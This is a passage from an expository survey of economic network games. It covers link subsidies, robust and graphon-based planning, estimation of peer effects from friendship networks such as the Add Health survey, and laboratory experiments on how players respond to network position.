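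Dasaratha and Shah prove that if t_ij is zero or positive, the best policy never subsidizes the link between i and j. If t_ij is negative, both players invest in the link, and the planner subsidizes both of their actions, then the best policy must also subsidize the link. The cost of forming links doesn't affect either result, because f scales both columns of costs equally. The proofs assume that the equilibrium changes smoothly around the best policy and that the planner would benefit from a larger budget.

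The conclusion reverses if players choose links without considering the game, as pupils might when they make friends for purely social reasons. The link's weight without subsidies is then 2t_ij/f. By the same comparison, a small link subsidy costs less than the equivalent action subsidies whenever t_ij is below β a_i a_j. Strong feedback makes actions large, and Dasaratha and Shah show that the planner subsidizes only links when the spectral radius of βG is close enough to 1. The budget must shrink towards zero as the spectral radius approaches 1, because otherwise the planner could push feedback past the threshold and make actions grow without limit.

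The cost comparison also applies to one-way links, which these theorems exclude. Suppose each pupil i chooses only how much to listen to pupil j, so that g_ij = h_ij. A small link subsidy then has the same effect as a subsidy for only pupil i's studying, but it costs less if the link's intrinsic value t_ij is negative and more if t_ij is positive.

### Planning against the worst case

A planner often has only estimates of who affects whom. *Robust Intervention in Networks* (Jeong, Lim and Shin, 2026) studies a planner who knows the average and variance of every weight g_ij but not how errors in different weights are correlated. The planner chooses an allocation x_j for each player, and player i's outcome is Σ_j g_ij x_j. The planner aims to bring the outcomes close to a target at a quadratic cost.

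Jeong and colleagues treat this as a game against an adversary, whom they call Nature. After seeing the allocation, Nature chooses how the errors are correlated so as to make the planner's expected loss as large as possible. If v_ij is the standard deviation of g_ij, the standard deviation of player i's outcome can be at most

Σ_j v_ij |x_j|

Nature reaches this maximum by making all the errors push player i's outcome in the same direction. The errors in two players' weights have the same sign if their allocations have the same sign, and opposite signs if their allocations have opposite signs. Nature's best reply therefore depends only on the signs of the allocations, which makes the planner's problem easy to solve.

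Suppose every player has four neighbours, the weights have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the target is 1 for everyone, and allocating x to a player costs x². A planner who ignores the uncertainty allocates 0.24 to each player. If the errors in the weights were independent, they would partly cancel, and the best allocation would be 0.19. The best allocation against the worst case is 0.12.

Jeong and colleagues apply the model to a central bank that lends to a few core banks and many peripheral ones. Their formula always gives peripheral banks a positive amount, even when the weights are certain, although they present this as a consequence of robustness. In a network of three core and seven peripheral banks, with an average weight of 1 and a cost of 1, a peripheral bank gets 15.4% as much as a core bank when the weights are certain and 14.9% as much when their standard deviation is 1. In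 this example, uncertainty roughly halves all the amounts but hardly changes how the central bank divides its lending.

It matters more when the planner has two different tools. In their supply chain, suppliers affect manufacturers and nothing comes back, so the network is as asymmetric as it can be. A government can support the suppliers or pay the manufacturers directly. With three suppliers, five manufacturers, and averages and costs of 1, the best allocations are:

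| Which effects are uncertain (standard deviation 1) | To each supplier | To each manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Suppliers' effects on manufacturers | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.03 |

If only the suppliers' effects are uncertain, the government moves its support to the manufacturers. If the manufacturers' effects are uncertain too, both fail together in the worst case, so shifting support from one group to the other offers no protection, and the government halves all its support.

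The main theorem doesn't assume symmetry, but it is not about an equilibrium. The matrix G turns allocations directly into outcomes, as M⁻¹ does in the network game. An appendix adds walks of two links, and the result about Nature's best reply still holds if errors in the influences on one player are independent of errors in the influences on another. This condition excludes uncertain symmetric networks, in which g_ij and g_ji are the same random number. Jeong and colleagues say that the result may fail for walks of three links or more. With strong feedback, these longer walks account for much of total activity, such as 35% in the mutual line at β = 0.5.

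### Knowing only how links form

At the opposite extreme, errors in different links are independent, and in a large network they average out. *Graphon games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2018) studies a planner who knows the random process that creates the links but not the resulting network. The paper describes the process with a graphon, a symmetric function W(x, y) with values between 0 and 1. Each player gets a position between 0 and 1, which might stand for a community or a place along a street. In one version, players at positions x and y form a link with probability W(x, y). With N players, each link has weight 1/N.

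In their first example, a quarter of the players belong to a red community and the rest to a blue one. Two players form a link with probability 0.8 if they belong to the same community and 0.1 if they don't. With β = 0.8 and standalone returns of 1, Parise and Ozdaglar draw networks of 16, 100 and 250 players. Individual actions vary a lot in the small networks, but nearly all members of a community take the same action in the large ones.

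We can calculate what they do by replacing each player's neighbours with their expected shares of the population:

a_red = 1 + 0.8 (0.25 × 0.8 a_red + 0.75 × 0.1 a_blue)

a_blue = 1 + 0.8 (0.25 × 0.1 a_red + 0.75 × 0.8 a_blue)

The equilibrium of the graphon game, which has infinitely many players, is about 1.33 for red players and 1.97 for blue players. Parise and Ozdaglar prove that the equilibrium of a large sampled network is close to this with high probability, and they bound the distance in terms of N.

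The planner can then solve the budget problem for the graphon and apply the answer to the real network. In this example, that means choosing two numbers, one for each community, instead of 250. With a large budget, the best policy follows the top component of the graphon and raises each blue player's return about 5.4 times as much as each red player's. Parise and Ozdaglar show that such policies do almost as well as the best policy for the actual network when there are enough players. The planner still has to know each player's community.

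*Graphon games* mostly assumes that the players know the network. Parise and Ozdaglar also consider players who know only the graphon, and show that the graphon equilibrium is then an approximate equilibrium. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) considers a planner who doesn't know the graphon but can observe one network generated from it.

Averaging works only if players have many links. If pupils have about five friends on average, regardless of school size, the number of friends per pupil varies by chance with a standard deviation of about two, even in large schools. The planner's policy can then miss real differences between members of the same community.

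Neuman and Tuschmann study games over time in which players' returns change at random and the planner can keep adjusting the intervention. Even proving that a best intervention exists is hard, because the planner chooses a whole path of changes for every player, and the usual argument, that a continuous function has a maximum on a closed and bounded region, fails in infinitely many dimensions. They instead look for an intervention that is the planner's best reply to the players' actions, where those actions are the players' best replies to the intervention. They show that the graphon game has exactly one such pair of intervention and actions, and that this intervention is nearly optimal in large finite networks, with explicit bounds on the shortfall.

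Both versions assume that W and the sampled networks are symmetric. Symmetry matters when the planner divides the budget among the graphon's components, but the averaging doesn't depend on it. If red players responded to blue players but not the reverse, a red player's neighbour aggregate would still be an average over many independent links, and we could solve two equations like the ones above.

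## Does the model fit what people and firms do?

A planner who wants to find the key player or divide a budget needs a value for β. Economists estimate it with a regression that has the same form as the best response. Suppose player i's standalone return depends on a characteristic x_i, such as parents' income, on the same characteristic among the neighbours, and on things the researcher can't observe, e_i:

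b_i = c + p x_i + q Σ_j g_ij x_j + e_i

Substituting this into the best response gives

a_i = c + β Σ_j g_ij a_j + p x_i + q Σ_j g_ij x_j + e_i

If each of a pupil's k_i friends has weight 1/k_i, the model becomes the linear-in-means model, the usual regression for peer effects. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009), in *Identification of peer effects through social networks*, point out that the linear-in-means model follows from quadratic payoffs and Nash play. The coefficient β measures the effect of friends' actions, and q measures the effect of their characteristics. If a school raises every pupil's standalone return by 1, everyone's action rises by 2 when β is 0.5, but by 1 when β is zero, however large q is.

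### The reflection problem

Charles Manski showed in 1993 that β and q can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose every pupil responds to the average of the whole class, including themselves. Averaging the regression over a large class gives an average action of (c + (p + q)x̄)/(1 − β), where x̄ is the class's average characteristic. Substituting this back into the regression gives

a_i = c/(1 − β) + p x_i + [(βp + q)/(1 − β)] x̄ + e_i

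We learn only p and the number in square brackets, however many classes we observe. If both equal 1, the data are consistent with β = 0.5 and q = 0, where pupils respond to each other's actions, and also with β = 0 and q = 1, where they don't. Manski called this the reflection problem.

Classmates may also act alike because they share a teacher or because similar families live near the school. Economists call these correlated effects.

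### Friends of friends

Networks can solve the reflection problem because friends usually have different friends. Suppose Ana's only friend is Ben, Ben's only friend is Chloe, and Chloe responds to nobody. If Chloe's parents' income rises by one unit, Chloe's action rises by p, Ben's by q + βp and Ana's by β(q + βp). Dividing Ana's change by Ben's gives β.

This works because Chloe's family characteristic is an instrumental variable, meaning that it shifts Ben's action and affects Ana's action only through Ben's. The method fails if q + βp is zero, because Ben then doesn't react to Chloe's family.

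Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin prove more generally that the data determine all the coefficients if q + βp is not zero and the matrices I, G and G² are linearly independent, meaning that none of the three is a weighted sum of the other two. In separate groups of three, where each pupil responds to the average of the other two, G² = ½I + ½G. A pupil's friends' friends are then the pupil and the pupil's friends, so there is no instrument. Groups of different sizes avoid this, and so does any network in which somebody has a friend's friend who is not a friend.

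The sufficient condition applies to any matrix G, so influence does not have to be symmetric. One-way links can even help satisfy it. For example, if two pupils name only each other as friends and a third names both of them, every friend's friend is already a friend or the pupil themselves. I, G and G² are still linearly independent, because the third pupil's position differs from that of the other two. If all links are mutual, a network with this friendship pattern can only consist of separate groups in which everyone is friends.

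To remove correlated effects shared by a whole school, the researcher subtracts the average equation of a pupil's friends from the pupil's own. I, G, G² and G³ must then be linearly independent, which is certain if some pair of pupils is at least three links apart. They are not independent in a star, where averaging gives G³ = G because every walk of three links ends on the same side as a walk of one.

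### What the estimates show

Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin apply the method to Add Health, a large survey of US adolescents who listed up to five male and five female best friends. The outcome is an index, from 0 to 4, of how many clubs and organizations a pupil belongs to. With 55,208 pupils, they estimate β at 0.467, with a standard error of 0.256. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.97. Raising everybody's return by one unit would raise actions by slightly less than one unit at the bottom of this range and by about 31 units at the top.

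In simulated schools of 240 pupils, estimates of β become less precise as friendships become more common. If two pupils are friends with a probability of 0.01, the standard error of β averages 0.01. At a probability of 0.1 it is 0.41, and at 0.2 it is 1.10, more than twice the true value of β. Precision falls because nearly everyone in a dense school is a friend of a friend, so this group varies little from pupil to pupil.

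Calvó-Armengol, Patacchini and Zenou (2009) used the same survey to study school results. They report that a one-standard-deviation increase in a pupil's Katz–Bonacich centrality raises school performance by about 7% of a standard deviation, after controlling for pupils' characteristics and unobserved differences between networks. This supports the model, but the effect is small.

Lung-Fei Lee, Xiaodong Liu, Patacchini and Zenou estimated peer effects in delinquency from Add Health data, then calculated which adolescent's removal would lower total delinquency the most. This adolescent, the key player, was not necessarily the most active delinquent. These are predictions from the fitted model, and nobody tested them by removing adolescents from the network.

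Firms influence one another through networks of both research alliances and market competition. König, Liu and Zenou (2019) combined a panel of research alliances with companies' annual reports. In their model, a firm's costs fall when its partners do more research, and its price falls when rivals in the same market produce more. They estimated positive spillovers from partners and negative effects from rivals, as the model predicts. They then ranked firms by the research subsidy that would raise welfare the most.

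Even a precise estimate of β only partly solves the planner's problem, because it doesn't show why people respond to each other. *Peer Effects in Networks*, a survey by Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, concludes that the payoffs behind peer effects are generally not identified. A β of 0.4 could mean that friends' studying makes an hour of a pupil's own study more productive, or that pupils dislike differing from their friends, as in the earlier matching payoff with γ = 2/3. If pupils are identical, everyone studies too little in the first case, but in the second the equilibrium is already the best outcome and a subsidy only distorts it.

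### How many friendships are mutual?

Friendship surveys produce asymmetric networks. Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues asked 84 people in one class to rate how well they knew each other and to predict how the others would rate them. People expected 94% of their friendships to be mutual, but only 53% were. In other surveys they examined, between 34% and 53% were mutual. If half of all nominations are returned, two thirds of linked pairs are one-way, because a mutual pair contains two nominations.

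Researchers treat unreturned friendship nominations in different ways. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin keep the direction of each nomination, so pupils respond only to the people they named. Calvó-Armengol, Patacchini and Zenou count two pupils as friends if either named the other, which makes the links symmetric.

Treating one-way influence as mutual can bias the estimate of β. Suppose that in many separate pairs of pupils, an extra hour of study by one pupil leads the other to study 0.6 hours more, but the second pupil's study has no effect on the first. A researcher records each link as mutual and estimates a single β, using each partner's family background as the instrument. If the partners' backgrounds are unrelated, the effect is 0.6 for half of the pupils and zero for the other half, so the estimate is 0.3.

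Keeping the direction of friendship nominations isn't always right either. An unreturned nomination may be a mutual friendship that one pupil forgot to list or had no room for, or it may be a one-way influence from a popular pupil to an admirer. The distinction also matters for the theory, since the network is rescalable when pupils average over mutual friends but not when they average over unreturned nominations.

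### Missing links and chosen friends

If a survey misses a friendship, a friend can look like a friend of a friend. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, suppose Ana is also friends with Chloe but the survey missed it. Ana responds to the average of both friends. If Chloe's characteristic raises Ben's action by some amount, it raises Ana's by (1 + β)/2 times as much. A researcher who takes this ratio for β gets 0.6 when the true value is 0.2. If β is zero, the researcher gets 0.5 and finds a peer effect that doesn't exist.

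Survey data miss some links. Pupils in the Add Health survey could list only ten friends, and Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin had to drop friends who attended other schools.

People also choose their friends. If popular pupils befriend each other and popularity also leads them to join more clubs, friends will join similar numbers of clubs even if they don't influence each other. Subtracting what all pupils in a school share doesn't remove this similarity, because popularity varies within the school. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin warn that their method then gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data.

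Their survey of the literature describes several ways around the problem. Researchers can study peers assigned at random, such as college roommates. They can also study random shocks, such as a programme assigned by lottery, and measure how far the effects spread along existing links. A third approach is to jointly model the outcome and how friendships form. Random assignment deals most directly with the choice of friends, but assigned roommates may influence each other less than friends do.

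### Zeros and several equilibria

The usual estimators also assume that actions can be any real number. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours point out that outcomes such as smoking cannot be negative, so the regression should have the same lower limit as the best response. Ignoring the limit distorts the estimate of β.

In the earlier four-player star with δ = 0.4, for example, the outer players face an aggregate of 0 and choose 1, while the centre faces an aggregate of 3 and chooses 0. A straight line through these two points has a slope of −1/3, which understates how strongly players react to one another.

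Estimating β is also harder when the model has several equilibria. To use maximum likelihood, a researcher must know how probable the observed actions are for each possible β. With several equilibria, that probability depends on how people end up in one of them, which the model doesn't specify.

When there are several equilibria, Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours suggest assuming either that all of them are equally likely, or that only the stable ones occur and those are equally likely. In the four-player line at δ = 0.8, the equilibrium in which everyone is active has probability 1/3 under the first assumption and zero under the second. Under either assumption, the researcher must calculate all the equilibria for every trial value of the parameters, which is slow in large networks. Bramoullé and Kranton mention that the researcher could instead estimate the selection rule from the data or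 accept a range of values for β.

These problems mostly arise with substitutes. In the averaging model with complements and β between 0 and 1, the equilibrium is unique. Limits still matter there, because the club index in the 2009 study runs only from 0 to 4, but the regression treats it as unbounded.

### Do people respond to the average?

The linear best response also assumes that when friends have equal weights, it doesn't matter which of them does more. If Ana's friends study 2, 4 and 9 hours, three more hours by the friend who studies 9 should affect her exactly as much as three more by the friend who studies 4.

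*Quantile Peer Effect Models* (Houndetoungan, 2025) tests the linear-quadratic model by letting people respond separately to several points in the distribution of their friends' actions, such as the lowest, the middle and the highest. The rest of the payoff stays linear-quadratic. The equilibrium is unique if the absolute values of the separate effects add up to less than 1, including in directed networks.

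In the Add Health data, the model needs only three or four such points. For many outcomes, including school achievement, smoking, drinking and exercise, the effect does not steadily rise or fall from the least to the most active friends, and friends in the middle can matter more or less than those at the extremes. The ranking of key players also changes, most of all for these outcomes, so a planner who relied on the average would sometimes choose the wrong person, even with a perfect map of the network.

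Chadha (2026), in *When the Norm is Wrong*, studies a decision with two options, whether households in Indian villages take up microfinance. In the model, each household responds to its beliefs about its neighbours, combined as

(Σ_j g_ij a_j^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a_j is the probability that neighbour j adopts, and the weights on a household's neighbours sum to 1. If ρ = 1, the result is the weighted average of the neighbours' probabilities. As ρ rises, it moves towards the highest of them. For three equally weighted neighbours with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, it rises from 0.3 towards 0.7.

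The data reject the average (p = 0.03) in favour of a value close to the highest. A model that assumes the average overstates the gain from neighbours' adoption more than threefold and understates the wish to conform by about 25%. These errors largely offset each other, so the model's estimate of the total peer effect for a household with a typical number of neighbours is only about 9% too large.

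The choice of households to subsidize changes much more. Chadha uses each version to divide a fixed budget to maximize adoption, and the two lists of households hardly overlap. Of the households chosen only under the estimated version, 62% are village leaders, compared with 12% of those chosen only under the linear one. The rankings and predicted gains come from the model, so we do not know how much adoption the subsidies would add in practice.

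The shape of the response is also uncertain. When Chadha splits villages by whether households own beds, richer villages respond to the neighbours most likely to adopt and poorer villages to the least likely. Other measures of wealth give different patterns. In simulations, ρ is hard to estimate from small samples. The model also treats all links as mutual.

If the linear form is wrong, the way researchers use friends of friends as instruments also has to change. *Who Matters to Whom?* (Tchuente, 2026) shows that the linear model is the special case in which the network always passes on an outside change in the same way. With other forms, the effect of a friend's friend depends on what everyone is doing, so researchers have to predict actions before constructing the instruments.

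### Playing the game in a laboratory

Experimenters can assign the network and the payoffs, which avoids the problems of missing links and chosen friends. Gallo and Yan (2015), in *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games*, recruited 234 people online for a game of complements. Each person played 40 rounds on one of four networks. In every round they moved to a random position and chose a whole number from 0 to 100. Standalone returns were 20, and β was 1/6 in the largest network and 0.1 in the others.

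That network has 21 positions. On each side, five people are all linked to one another, and a chain of three people joins the two sides. Four of the five on each side also have an outer neighbour with no other links. The table gives average choices in the last ten rounds, and its last column gives the best response to the neighbours' average choices.

| Network and position | Equilibrium | Average choice | Best response to neighbours' averages |
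|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 9 | 25 | 29.3 | 25.9 |
| Wheel of 9, hub | 44 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Wheel of 9, rim | 31 | 34.9 | 32.1 |
| 21 people, in a group of five with an outer neighbour | 77 | 79.0 | 78.5 |
| 21 people, end of the chain | 38 | 40.8 | 39.7 |
| 21 people, middle of the chain | 33 | 39.0 | 33.6 |
| 21 people, outer | 33 | 34.6 | 33.2 |

In the circle, people choose more than the equilibrium amount, which makes everyone better off when all do it. They would gain the most if all chose 33, and their choices settle about halfway between the equilibrium and 33. This cooperation is weaker in the wheel and disappears in the two larger networks, where Gallo and Yan cannot statistically distinguish the average choice at any position from the equilibrium.

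The exception is the person in the middle of the chain, who has two neighbours. Neither neighbour is very active, so the equilibrium action is the same as for an outer person, whose single neighbour is very active. But players in the middle choose about as much as players at the ends of the chain, who also have two neighbours. When Gallo and Yan compare only the outer and chain positions, the number of neighbours predicts choices and centrality adds nothing. Among the players in the two larger networks who explained their choices, about two thirds mentioned the number of connections, and nobody mentioned their neighbours' connections.

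The evidence for this rule of thumb rests on small differences between a few positions, and the gap between the middle of the chain and the outer positions is significant only at the 10% level. But people plausibly rely on what they can easily count. *Perception of own centrality in social networks* (2025) reports that few participants could estimate their own popularity accurately and even fewer could place their centrality in the right tenth of the group.

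Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice*, tested games with complements and games with substitutes on two networks of 25 players. One network had a core of five linked players, each with four outer neighbours, and the other was random. Standalone returns were 10, and β was 0.1 for complements and −0.1 for substitutes. After each of the 40 rounds, players saw everyone's choices and payoffs.

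Players' actions rose with centrality, but less steeply than in equilibrium. For each extra unit of equilibrium action, actual choices rose by 0.88 in the core network with substitutes and by 0.65 to 0.68 in the other three cases. Average payoffs were below the equilibrium level in three of the four cases, so generosity towards the group can't explain this. Simulated best responses converge quickly to the equilibrium, so players were not simply best-responding.

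Choi and colleagues suggest that players copy whoever does best in a similar position. With complements, a core player who does slightly more helps the other core players too. Copying rewards doing better than them, so it settles on an action below the best response. With substitutes, doing more hurts the other core players, so copying settles on an action above it. The predictions are close to actual play:

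| Core network | Equilibrium | Fitted to actual play | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, core | 25 | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Complements, outer | 12.5 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Substitutes, core | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Substitutes, outer | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The two experiments gave different results about what players respond to. Choi and colleagues also used networks in which centrality does not always rise with the number of neighbours, and their players did respond to centrality. These players saw everyone's choices and payoffs, while Gallo and Yan's saw only their neighbours' choices and their own points. This may explain the difference, since players can copy a successful player without calculating centrality.

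Both experiments use mutual links and equal standalone returns, so the most central player is both the most active and the most influential in equilibrium. The results therefore can't show how people behave when the most active player isn't the most influential.

Players do worse when they also choose their links. *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games* (Horváth, 2025) reports an experiment in which players' efforts were complements. Players made more effort than the equilibrium level for the network they formed, but their payoffs were below the equilibrium level because they formed too few links. They linked to the players who made the most effort and ignored less active ones, even when linking to them would have raised their own payoffs. Lowering the cost of links did not significantly increase their number.

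When actions are strategic substitutes, coordination is a problem even on a fixed network. *Network Structure and Strategic Investments* (Rosenkranz and Weitzel, 2011) tested Bramoullé and Kranton's local public goods game, which can have many equilibria. Groups often failed to coordinate, and their success rate depended strongly on the network. But when play did converge, it almost always reached one of the predicted equilibria.
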